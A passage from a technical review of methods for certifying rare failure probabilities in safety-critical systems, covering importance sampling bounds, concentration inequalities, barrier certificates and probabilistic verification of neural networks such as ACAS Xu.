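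That one-sided requirement is itself hard to meet. Suppose each of 20 inputs is either normal or extreme, and the system passes if at most nine are extreme and fails if at least eleven are. With exactly ten extreme inputs, any pattern of passes and failures is consistent with monotonicity. None of these 184,756 combinations is at least as extreme as another in every input, so a safe result for one doesn't show that any other is safe, and the tester has to run each safe combination to remove it from the outer set. With 30 inputs, 155 million combinations have exactly 15 extreme inputs.

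This is a worst case, and a real failure boundary may depend mainly on a few inputs. But *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* reports that in practice the bounds loosen very quickly as dimension increases, and attributes this mainly to the difficulty of exploring the failure boundary.

### Accepting or rejecting a system

Suppose a regulator accepts a system if the upper bound on its failure probability μ is at most a limit τ. Ignoring sampling error, the regulator never accepts a system with μ above τ if the bound is valid. But if the conservativeness ratio is c, the regulator also rejects every acceptable system whose μ lies between τ/c and τ. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and c = 10, a system needs a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ to pass.

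How much work it takes the developer to reduce μ tenfold depends on the system. If the system fails when one normally distributed input crosses a threshold, lowering μ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ means raising the threshold from 5.6 to 6.0 standard deviations, which may be a modest design change. If the remaining failures come from rare software faults unrelated to any safety margin, the same reduction could mean finding and fixing nine-tenths of those faults.

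A further run can also reverse a rejection. In the two-sided example, μ is 1.38 × 10⁻³ and the upper bound is 2.66 × 10⁻³, so with a limit of 2 × 10⁻³ an acceptable system is rejected. The lower bound from the failing runs, 4.97 × 10⁻⁴, is below the limit, so these runs do not show that the system is unsafe. Adding the safe run at −2.9 would reduce the upper bound to 1.97 × 10⁻³, and the system would pass.

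Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods for critical systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft, and argues for upper bounds in certification. Many surrogate-based estimates converge to μ as the number of runs grows, but he considers this too weak for certification authorities, because a computationally demanding simulator can't be run enough times to get near the limit. He wants guarantees that hold for the runs actually available. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* pursues the same aim for importance sampling.

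Bousquet also asks that the bound converge to the true probability and ideally have the same order of magnitude. If μ is about 10⁻⁸, the bound should be well below 10⁻⁷, so c should be well below 10. He concludes that obtaining suitable guarantees from surrogates is still hard.

### Choosing between designs

Engineers also use failure probabilities to decide which of two designs is safer. If both bounds have the same c, their order is correct. If not, the order is wrong whenever the ratio of the two values of c exceeds the ratio of the two failure probabilities.

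Suppose design A fails when a normal input reaches 4.2 and design B when it reaches 4.0. The tester has safe runs up to 3.7 for A and 3.9 for B:

| | Failure probability μ | Upper bound ν | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 |
| Design B | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |

A is more than twice as safe, but its upper bound on failure probability is more than twice as high. The order is reversed only because of where the tester happened to run the simulator. More second-stage draws would make the wrong order look more certain.

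Arief, Cen and colleagues developed Deep IS partly for this reason. They argue that the true error rate is far more meaningful than an upper bound for choosing between competing perception systems, which often have very similar error rates. They still consider the upper-bound estimator more efficient when the tester needs only a bound.

The objection is strongest for close competitors. If the upper bound for one design is below the lower bound for the other, the first is safer whatever the two values of c are. When the intervals overlap, as they would for A and B, the tester can narrow them with more runs near the failure boundaries or estimate μ directly. Monotonicity can also help with the direct estimate. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) combines bounds from a specially designed series of runs with a maximum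 likelihood estimate of μ, and shows that this estimate converges faster than naive Monte Carlo under mild conditions.

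## From an estimate to a confidence limit

An estimate of the outer probability ν is not yet an upper confidence limit on μ. The estimate ν̂ falls below ν about half the time, and these low estimates stay above μ only if the outer set is loose enough. In the two-sided example, ν is 1.93 times μ and 10,000 draws give a standard error of 2.6% of ν, so an estimate below μ is practically impossible. But the tester does not know the conservativeness ratio c. As the outer set gets tighter, c approaches 1 and the share of estimates below μ approaches one half.

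Deep-PrAE's relaxed certificate almost gives a confidence limit. If ν̂ falls below (1 − ε)μ with probability at most δ, then ν̂/(1 − ε) is at least μ with probability at least 1 − δ. But the certificate only describes how n grows as failures become rarer. To choose n for a particular system, the tester needs the variance ratio V, which is unknown, and an estimate of V from the same draws can be far too low.

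### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook 95% upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 estimated standard errors. It works if the average of the outputs is roughly normally distributed and their spread in the sample is close to their true spread. Neither condition holds when a few rare draws carry very large weights.

Suppose one region holds half of the failure probability, and the proposal reaches it once in 10,000 draws on average. A series of 10,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing this region. When it does, the estimate is about half the true value, and the standard error is also too small. A nominal 95% upper limit is therefore too low in at least 37% of series instead of 5%.

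When the proposal's tail is much thinner than that of p, the weights can have infinite variance, and the normal approximation then has no basis.

### A cap on every weight

A complete set of dominating points removes this problem, because it gives an upper limit on every weight that can enter the estimate. The argument given earlier for Gaussian mixtures carries over to the outer set and to the exponential twists that Arief and colleagues use for other light-tailed distributions. Let a_j be the dominating points of the outer set and α_j their shares of the proposal. Component j has density

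q_j(x) = p(x) · exp(s_j·x − λ(s_j)),

where the twist s_j places the mean of the component at a_j. The density of the whole mixture is at least α_j · q_j(x), and I(a_j) = s_j·a_j − λ(s_j), so the weight L(x) is at most

exp(−I(a_j)) · exp(−s_j·(x − a_j))/α_j.

Every x in the outer set lies on or beyond the plane through some a_j, and for that j the second exponential is at most 1. No weight on the outer set can therefore exceed

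B = max over j of exp(−I(a_j))/α_j.

Draws outside the outer set contribute zero, so every output Z lies between 0 and B. The tester can calculate B before making any draws. If the search used a small tolerance t, the tester must multiply B by exp(t) to cover the thin strips that the search left out.

The proof fails if the search missed a dominating point. In the earlier example with failures above 4 and below −3, the proposal N(4, 1) gives a draw x the weight exp(8 − 4x), which grows without bound as x becomes more negative. No finite B exists, so the tester cannot compute a confidence limit this way. The textbook formula gave a limit for this example that was 42 times too low.

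### Two inequalities for bounded outputs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can fall below its mean. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in a form that the tester can apply directly to Z/B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ν ≤ ν̂ + B · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Since μ is at most ν, the right-hand side is an upper confidence limit on μ. It holds for every n and requires no normal approximation.

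Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outputs, and most outputs are far below B. Bennett's inequality gives a smaller margin when the variance is small, but the tester does not know the variance. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance s² and pay for this with slightly larger constants. Their empirical Bernstein bound, rescaled to outputs between 0 and B, is

ν ≤ ν̂ + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

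According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the 2 in ln(2/δ) comes from splitting δ between two possible errors, a sample variance that is too low and an average that is too low. The last term allows for large weights that the sample missed by chance.

In the two-sided example, the outer set consists of the inputs at or below −2.8 and those at or above 3.7, and ν is 2.66 × 10⁻³. With equal shares, the point −2.8 determines the cap, which is B = exp(−3.92)/0.5 ≈ 0.040. The table gives the 95% limits for 10,000 draws whose average and variance match their true values:

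| Method | Margin | Upper limit | Excess over ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.78 × 10⁻³ | 4% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.88 × 10⁻³ | 8% |
| Hoeffding | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.15 × 10⁻³ | 18% |

The guarantee requires only a small margin here. The draws need only the classifier, so the tester can easily make a million of them, which shrinks the empirical Bernstein margin to 0.7% of ν.

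For failures as common as these, 10,000 naive simulator runs would give a smaller upper limit, about 2.2 × 10⁻³ if 14 of them fail. The capped weights do better when failures are much rarer. If the outer set contains every input above 5.6, for example, ν is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and B is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 draws is again about 18% of ν, because B shrinks almost as fast as ν.

The remaining looseness comes from the outer set, and the correction factor 1/c can reduce it here too. If the system fails in 52 of 100 simulator runs on inputs drawn from p within the outer set, the exact 95% upper limit on this factor is 0.61. Multiplying this by the limit on ν from a million draws gives a limit on μ of about 1.6 × 10⁻³. The true value is 1.38 × 10⁻³. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence in their product is at least 90%.

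All these limits assume that the tester fixes the outer set, the inequality and n before looking at the draws. A tester who keeps drawing until the limit drops below a target has more than one chance to be wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem with a version of the empirical Bernstein bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

### Defensive mixtures

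If the tester cannot find all the dominating points, there is a simpler way to cap the weights. A defensive mixture keeps a share r of the environment distribution in the proposal:

q(x) = (1 − r) · s(x) + r · p(x),

where s is whatever distribution the search produced. Since q(x) is at least r · p(x) everywhere, no weight exceeds 1/r. The protection costs little variance. If s was a good proposal, the mean of Z² rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r), or 11% when r is 10%.

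For the earlier system with failures above 4 and below −3, we can replace the proposal N(4, 1) with a mixture that draws a tenth of its inputs from p. In a series of 10,000 draws, about 1,000 come from p, and on average 1.35 of these land in the lower region. The estimate is still far too low in the 26% of series with no such draw. But the empirical Bernstein limit, with a cap of 10, is always at least 8.6 × 10⁻³, about six times μ, so it is valid but loose.

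The same calculation shows why defensive mixtures alone cannot certify very rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is about 8.6/(rn) regardless of the sampled values, which is larger than the 3/n bound from naive Monte Carlo with no observed failures. The defensive cap stays at 1/r as failures become rarer, whereas the dominating-point cap B shrinks with ν.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

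*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* combines a defensive mixture with the empirical Bernstein bound. A viable initial set contains the starting conditions from which a controlled system meets its specification. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model, so some of its points may fail in a more realistic simulator. Dietrich and colleagues seek an upper confidence limit on the probability that a random starting point in the set leads to failure.

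They first train a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolation method, to predict which starting points fail. Most training runs start at uncertain points near the predicted boundary, and the rest start at random points so that the search does not get stuck in one place. They then enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and mix a uniform distribution over it with p. The limit holds even if the polytope misses some failures, because the share of p in the mixture caps the weights everywhere, but a poor polytope makes the limit looser.

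In the first test, a car must brake behind another. The initial set was computed for a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3. In 100 million naive runs, about 0.845% of the starting points led to a collision. The gap between the weighted limit and this value shrank roughly like 1/n, while the gap for the exact binomial limit from naive runs shrank like 1/√n.

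Dietrich and colleagues expect the faster 1/n rate when the polytope matches the failure region, because the variance then approaches zero. But with a fixed share of p, some draws pass and others fail, so the variance stays positive even for a perfect polytope. The 1/n rate can last only while the last term of the bound is larger than the square-root term. With enough draws, the square-root term becomes larger and the rate returns to 1/√n.

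The second test is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which must stay at a height of 0.92 to 1.5 metres after a one-second settling period. The learned region missed some failures. With a million runs and an error probability of one in a million, the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit was 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137, so weighting removed most of the margin between the binomial limit and the true value.

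The failure probability in both tests is about 1%, which naive Monte Carlo can easily estimate. With the quadrotor's settings, the last term of the bound alone is 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the limit cannot be lower than that, however rare failures are. A million naive runs without a failure would give a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence.

### Proposals learned from earlier runs

Testers usually fit the proposal to earlier samples, so the proposal is itself random. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) studies how errors in the fit affect the final estimate. In the paper's setting, the tester uses N pilot samples from a target distribution to build a kernel density estimate, a smooth density made by placing a small bump at each sample. The tester then draws n samples from this density and weights them.

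For a failure probability, the ideal target is p restricted to S. Their bound on the average error, as a fraction of μ, then becomes

(1/√n) · (1 + (4nA)^(1/3))^(3/2),

where A is the expected area between the learned density and the target. When A is 0.01, the bound is 24% for 10,000 draws and never falls below 20%, however large n is.

A better proof could not remove this floor. For every n, Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues construct a target with two narrow peaks of equal probability. With probability 2⁻ᴺ, all N pilot samples come from the left-hand peak. The learned proposal then covers only that peak, and the n draws will probably never reach the other. The average error therefore stays above a constant that depends on N but not on n, so more draws cannot bring it to zero. The constant may be tiny, since 2⁻ᴺ is already below one in a thousand for N = 10.

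A defensive component restores the 1/√n rate. Here it is a fixed heavy-tailed density, because the tester may be unable to sample from the target directly. Too small a share of the mixture leaves the weights unstable where the learned density is too low, and too large a share wastes draws. The analysis suggests a share that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+4)), where N is the number of pilot samples and d is the number of inputs. The remaining penalty for the imperfect fit shrinks only like N^(−1/(2d+8)), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many pilot samples with one input and about 270 billion times as many with 15.

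They illustrate the theory by estimating the mean of (x − 5)² under a one-dimensional Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. The learned density uses Gaussian bumps, whose tails shrink much faster, so its weights have infinite variance. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the estimates were unstable without a defensive component, but giving that component a moderate or gradually shrinking share stabilised them. The experiment shows the effect of thin tails but does not involve a rare failure.

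None of these results gives a confidence limit, because they bound the average error and contain constants that depend on the unknown target. Even a known bound of 24% on the average error would be too weak for a 95% limit, because the estimate could still be zero in almost a quarter of all series.

### Whether fresh tests can replace monotonicity

A tester who doubts monotonicity can check the classifier with fresh draws from p, but this takes as many draws as naive Monte Carlo. Drawing the test inputs from another distribution might seem to require fewer.

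Let D be the region outside the learned set that nobody has proved safe. The tester draws n new inputs from a distribution q, runs the simulator on those that land in D, and sees no failure. By the rule of three, the missed failures have probability at most 3/n under q, with 95% confidence. If M is the largest value of p(x)/q(x) over D, the probability of these failures under p is at most 3M/n. Adding this to the limit for the learned set gives a limit on μ that does not assume monotonicity.

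The limit depends on M, the maximum of p/q. For the mixture of N(−2.8, 1) and N(3.7, 1), p/q reaches about 180 between the two peaks, so 10,000 failure-free draws show only that the missed probability is below 5.4%. The same number of naive runs without a failure would show that it is below 0.03%, so a proposal that concentrates on known failures is a poor choice for finding others.

A better q can lower the confidence limit only to 3w/n, where w is the probability of D under p. Since p is at most M times q throughout D, w is at most M times the probability of D under q, and therefore at most M. Sampling from p restricted to D gives M = w. If nobody has proved any region safe, D is everything outside the learned set and w is almost 1, so the limit is about 3/n, as for naive Monte Carlo.

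Choosing the test inputs more cleverly does not help either. If D is divided into a vast number of tiny cells, and each cell fails independently with probability m/w, the system's total failure probability within D is very close to m. Any n tests, even if each depends on the results of the earlier ones, all pass with probability at least (1 − m/w)ⁿ. Some such system must therefore pass all the tests at least that often. A method that reports a limit below m after n passes would be wrong every time this system passes them all. To keep such errors to 5%, the reported limit must be at least about 3w/n.

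Only knowledge about untested inputs can make w small. In the two-sided example, monotonicity and two safe runs are enough to prove that inputs carrying 99.7% of the probability are safe. Without monotonicity, the same runs would show only that the two tested inputs are safe.

Such knowledge can also come from the system's own code. Ray and Thakkar describe a small safety monitor that always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, while larger inputs may trigger a fault under a condition too complicated for a solver, a program that checks logical statements. One call to the solver proves that inputs below 50 cannot trigger the fault, which leaves w = 0.0057. If 1,000 runs on the remaining inputs all pass, the 95% limit on the fault's probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 175,000 passing runs to reach the same limit.

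## Upper bounds proved from the system's equations

For Ray and Thakkar's safety monitor, a solver proved part of the input space safe and tests covered the rest. A tester who has equations for the whole system can sometimes prove an upper bound on μ without running any tests. The proofs in this section all use one inequality. Let h be a function of the input that is never negative and is at least 1 at every failing input. Then h(x) is never smaller than the failure indicator, and averaging both over p gives

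μ ≤ E[h(X)].

If h is the indicator of an outer set, E[h(X)] is the outer probability ν. Other functions can be easier to average. For a standard normal input that fails at 4 or above, h(x) = exp(s(x − 4)) qualifies for every s > 0. Its mean is exp(s²/2 − 4s), which is smallest at s = 4. The result, exp(−8), is called the Chernoff bound. The rate function gave the same number earlier as a rough approximation to μ, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The choice of h determines how loose the bound is:

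| h(x) | E[h(X)] | Conservativeness ratio c |
|---|---|---|
| (x/4)² | 0.0625 | 2,000 |
| (x/4)⁴ | 0.012 | 370 |
| (x/4)¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 |
| exp(4x − 16) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 1 if x ≥ 3.7, otherwise 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |

### Polynomials and sums of squares

The mean of a polynomial in X depends only on the moments of X, which are the means of its powers. A tester who knows a few moments can therefore bound μ without knowing the rest of the distribution. If X has mean 0 and variance 1, the function h(x) = ((x + 1/4)/(17/4))² gives a bound of 1/17, or 5.9%. These two moments cannot give a smaller bound, because a variable that equals 4 with probability 1/17 and −1/4 otherwise has the same mean and variance and fails with probability exactly 1/17. If X is normal, though, the bound is about 1,900 times the true failure probability.

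With many inputs, a computer has to find the polynomial. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, so the search uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, namely that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For the h above, the proof that it is at least 1 on the failure set is the identity

h(x) − 1 = (16/289)(x − 4)² + (8/17)(x − 4).

The first term is a square, and the second is non-negative whenever x ≥ 4. Searching for identities of this form is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle. Raising the degree allows more identities and can tighten the bound.

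In *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, Loureiro and Cunis (2026) apply this to systems that follow known differential equations from a random starting state. They look for a polynomial in state and time that is never negative, is at least 1 in the unsafe region and never increases along a trajectory. The polynomial must then be at least 1 at time zero for any starting state that leads to the unsafe region, so the polynomial at time zero can serve as h.

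The first example has one variable, whose starting value lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and has mean 0 and second moment 0.05. The unsafe region runs from 0.5 to 1. The computed bound settles at about 0.31. Solving the equation by hand shows that a trajectory becomes unsafe within the time limit if it starts at 0.33 or above. The worst distribution with these moments puts probability 0.314 there, so the bound is almost exactly the highest failure probability possible with these moments. For one distribution with the same moments, simulation gave a failure probability of only 0.079.

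The second example models an uncontrolled object passing a satellite, using two position and two velocity variables. The bound on the probability of entering a region around the satellite levelled off at 0.618, and the solver took 51 seconds on a laptop processor. Allowing an error of 0.8% in the moments raised the bound to 0.909. For a region far from the expected path, the bound was still 0.52, which Loureiro and Cunis think is probably far above the true value. They also had to replace the law of gravity, which is not polynomial, with a second-order approximation, and they acknowledge this may compromise the bound's rigour.

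*Unsafe Probabilities and Risk Contours for Stochastic Processes using Convex Optimization* (2024) derives a series of bounds that converges to the true probability of becoming unsafe for systems subject to random disturbances throughout the run. Getting close to that probability may require polynomials of high degree, though, and the number of coefficients grows quickly. A polynomial of degree 8 has 495 coefficients with four variables and about 3.1 million with twenty.

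### Barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate bounds the chance that a system leaves its safe set at any time during a run. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, present software that finds such certificates for systems whose next state is a known function of the current one plus Gaussian noise. The certificate is a non-negative function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

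- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- B is at most η at every permitted starting state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step exceeds its current value by at most β.

The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then at most η + Nβ. If each run is stopped as soon as the system leaves the safe set, the expected value of B starts at no more than η and increases by at most β per step, so it is at most η + Nβ at the end. Every run that left the safe set ends with B at 1 or more, so the final value of B serves as h.

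Suppose a vehicle starts at the centre of its lane. At each step its offset x halves, and then a normal disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres is added. The vehicle fails if the offset reaches 1 metre in either direction within ten steps. With B(x) = x², the expected value of B after one step is x²/4 + 0.01, so η is 0, β is 0.01 and the bound is 10%. The true probability is below 10⁻¹⁶. The exponential barrier B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)) satisfies the same conditions with much smaller constants and gives a valid bound of 6.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than a hundred billion times smaller than the first.

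If β is zero, B is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never rises, and the bound is η for a run of any length. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for systems whose equations allow several possible next states. In the lane example, no such bound can be below 1, because fresh Gaussian noise at every step eventually pushes the vehicle out with probability 1. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) relaxes the supermartingale condition by imposing it only at every k-th step and limiting the expected growth in between, which makes a suitable B easier to find.

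Polynomial barriers can be very loose. A polynomial that has to be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set often cannot fall steeply enough inside it. A piecewise constant barrier avoids this by dividing the safe set into cells and giving each cell its own value. The software first bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, and a linear program then chooses the values. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) compares the alternatives on a linear system with two variables:

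| Barrier | Upper bound on failure | Optimisation time |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 41.8% | 0.014 s |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 41.8% | 0.27 s |
| Neural network, two results | 41.5% and 6.0% | over an hour each |
| Piecewise constant, 64 cells | 0.8% | 0.04 s |
| Piecewise constant, 225 cells | 0.2% | 0.44 s |

Doubling the polynomial's degree did not improve its bound, while using cells lowered the bound by a factor of 50 or more. But cells require much more computation as the number of variables grows. Eight intervals per variable make 64 cells in two dimensions but 262,144 in six, with 69 billion pairs of cells to consider.

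Mazouz and colleagues tested their software on systems with one to six variables over ten steps. The main text reports that it was 5 to 1,000 times faster than its closest competitor, but the abstract reports up to four orders of magnitude. For a four-variable model of a unicycle, piecewise constant barriers gave a useful bound and polynomial barriers did not. Another method constructs polynomial barriers using Bernstein polynomials and has better convergence rates in theory, but in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025) it ran out of time and memory on higher-dimensional problems before it could converge.

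When the number of states is small enough, dynamic programming can calculate the failure probability itself by working backwards from the last step. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that a barrier of this general type lies above that probability at every step. Using a barrier saves computation but overestimates the failure probability.

### Neural networks, box by box

A trained neural network is an explicit formula, so software can calculate limits on its output for a whole box of inputs. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, calculates the limits one operation at a time. For example, a network might compute f(x) = max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) and fail if f(x) is negative. For x between 0 and 2, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore places f between −1 and 2, which does not exclude a failure. Splitting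 the interval at 1 gives a lower limit of 0 in each half, so the whole interval is safe.

Probabilistic verification repeats such splits until most boxes are provably safe or provably failing. With independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. One minus the total probability of the safe boxes is an upper bound on μ, and the total probability of the failing boxes is a lower bound. The region outside the safe boxes is an outer set, so the method uses the same idea as the safe hull without assuming monotonicity.

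Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) emphasise in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that such bounds hold with certainty, unlike confidence limits. They tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. The method took 21 seconds on average on a robustness problem for these networks, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. No method is likely to be fast on every network, because the general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

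The choice of where to split affects how long the computation takes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample the network near its failure boundary and fit a regression tree to the results. They use the tree to propose large boxes that stay clear of the boundary. A separate program then tries to prove each box safe or failing, so misleading samples waste time but do not invalidate the bound.

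On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. For one network, the failure probability lies between 2.8% and 7.7%, so c is at most 2.7. For another, the upper bound is 1.5% and the lower bound is zero to the precision reported, which leaves c essentially unknown. A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs had gaps of 8 to 65 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds. If the boundary depends on every input, halving the sides of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability, but requires about 16 times as many boxes along the boundary with five inputs and 256 times as many with nine.

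These upper bounds are far above the probabilities that matter in a safety case. Rare failures don't necessarily make the method harder, because a boundary far from normal conditions passes through boxes with little probability. But the software has to prove almost all of the remaining space safe. Li and colleagues stopped refining boxes with a probability below 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu and below 10⁻³ for the rocket. To certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the total probability of all undecided boxes must stay below 10⁻⁸, and a single box near the ACAS Xu cut-off has about a thousand times that probability.

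*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's internal units instead of its inputs. A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative gives two cases, and the unit is linear in each. After enough splits, the network is linear in every case. This suits networks with many inputs, and the method verified some image classifiers with 3,072 inputs within a limit of 120 seconds. It often ran out of time on larger convolutional networks, and solved 33% of the problems in the hardest colour-image set. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, splitting on the inputs solved 92% of the problems, compared with 48% for *BaB-prob*.

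These tests checked only whether the network behaves correctly with probability at least 95%. Wang and Tsiotras used Monte Carlo to estimate the probability of each case, because exact calculation takes too long in high dimensions. The theory gives a proof, but results based on these estimates hold only with high confidence, which they report is above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

All these calculations need the input distribution. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) replaces it with a set of distributions that fit the available information, including what is known about the dependence between inputs. It then calculates the smallest and largest probability each box could have. This bound is looser, but it does not depend on a single assumed p.

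### Monotone models in structural engineering

Structural engineers have long used monotonicity to bound failure probabilities without sampling. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of failure probabilities* (2010) describes a family of methods that de Rocquigny proposed in 2009. The engineer runs the model at chosen points and derives the same safe and failing regions as for the safe hull and the inner set, but calculates their probabilities exactly. This gives lower and upper bounds on μ, and each useful run narrows the gap between them.

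Consider again the system that fails when the sum of two standard normal inputs is at least 5.7, now counting failures with a negative input as well. Safe runs at (1, 4), (3, 2.5) and (4.5, 0.5) prove a staircase-shaped region safe. Cutting it into three vertical strips gives its probability:

Φ(1)Φ(4) + [Φ(3) − Φ(1)]Φ(2.5) + [Φ(4.5) − Φ(3)]Φ(0.5) = 0.99858,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The upper bound on μ is therefore 1.4 × 10⁻³. The true value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so c is about 51. A fourth safe run at (2, 3.6) would lower the bound to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

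Bousquet reports that bounds of this kind have supported the safety analysis of industrial systems. He notes that the model's output need not be monotone everywhere, as long as the boundary between safe and failing inputs is monotone. Calculating the region's probability exactly is practical only with few inputs, and with more, engineers need special numerical methods. If they estimate the probability by sampling, the result is again a confidence limit.

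*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) also uses monotonicity, but in component reliabilities rather than the conditions of a simulated run. It covers systems of independent components in which improving a component never makes the system less reliable. If each component's reliability lies in a known interval, computing the system's reliability with all components at their lowest values, then with all at their highest, gives exact limits for every combination in between.

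### When the equations or assumptions are wrong

A bound proved from correct equations accounts for every failure region, even an isolated one, because h must be at least 1 in all of them. For the system that fails above 4 or below −3, adding one exponential function for each side gives a bound of exp(−8) + exp(−4.5), or 1.1%. This bound is 8 times μ, whereas the estimate from the proposal that did not cover the lower region was far below μ.

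These bounds require knowledge that a black-box tester doesn't have. A safe hull requires test results and knowledge of which direction of each input is more dangerous. A barrier certificate requires the equation for every step and the distribution of the noise, and network verification requires all the weights. Network verification also covers only the network, so bounding the risk of a collision requires equations for the sensors, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic as well.

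A small error in p can also make a bound false. If the standard deviation of the input in the first example is 1.2 instead of 1, the probability of reaching 4 is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the Chernoff bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The bound of 1/17, or 5.9%, is still well above the true probability, although the correct variance would give 8.3%. A sampled outer set is also vulnerable to errors in p.

The methods differ in how a tester might discover an error in the assumptions about the system. The simulator runs used to build a safe hull can show that the system isn't monotone. With equations, the tester can compare predicted and simulated trajectories, but agreement in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that the equations hold in extreme ones. Rounding can also invalidate a bound computed by semidefinite programming. Solvers commonly stop at a tolerance of around 10⁻⁸, so a bound of that size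 needs a separate check in exact arithmetic.

Tests can also cover the inputs that network verification leaves undecided, as they did for Ray and Thakkar's monitor. If the ACAS Xu network with an upper bound of 1.5% passed a million tests on inputs drawn from p within the part not yet proved safe, the bound would fall to 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence.

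## Tests on problems whose answer is known

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on three artificial failure sets for which they could calculate μ separately, because μ is unknown on a real simulator and the bound can't be compared with it. They compared the method with cross-entropy, naive Monte Carlo and, for the smallest problem, multilevel splitting.

### Two inputs and a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴

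The smallest problem has two independent normal inputs with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. The risk score is a sum of four S-shaped functions, and the system fails when the score exceeds γ, which ranged from 1 to 2. At γ = 1.8, the failure probability μ is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, about the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ runs for a relative error of 10%.

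The reference value is also an estimate, based on 50,000 draws from a mixture built with full knowledge of the failure set. The mixture has a component at each of the two dominating points, so the estimate's error should be a few per cent at most.

Deep-PrAE used 10,000 labelled runs to build the outer set and 20,000 draws to estimate its probability. The labelled runs came from a cross-entropy search with a single Gaussian, which had found only one of the two dominating points.

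| Method | Result compared with the reference value |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one Gaussian | About 50% too low |
| Multilevel splitting | 30–40% too low |
| Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | Close |
| Deep-PrAE counting only true failures | Close |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | Above it at every γ |
| Upper bound from the safe hull alone | Above it at every γ, and up to 100 times the Deep-PrAE bound |

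The single-Gaussian search gave an estimated relative error below 5% for every γ below 2, although its probability estimate was half the true value. The under-estimation theorem predicts this pattern when a search misses a region. Adding a second Gaussian fixed the problem, but someone testing a black-box system would not know that two were needed.

Deep-PrAE got a valid bound from the same poor search because it counts unexplored inputs as failures. In the published illustration, the network's final threshold was 0.74, higher than the usual 0.5. At 0.5, the trained network classified more inputs as failures than the safe hull required, so raising the threshold tightened the bound.

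The safe hull's looser bound is puzzling. Arief and colleagues attribute it to the hull's many redundant dominating points (64 in their illustration), but extra dominating points increase an estimate's variance without changing its mean. If both methods use the same safe runs, the learned set contains everything outside the hull, so the probability of falling outside the hull cannot exceed that of the learned set. Sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation, since a non-negative unbiased estimate exceeds 100 times its mean at most 1% of the time.

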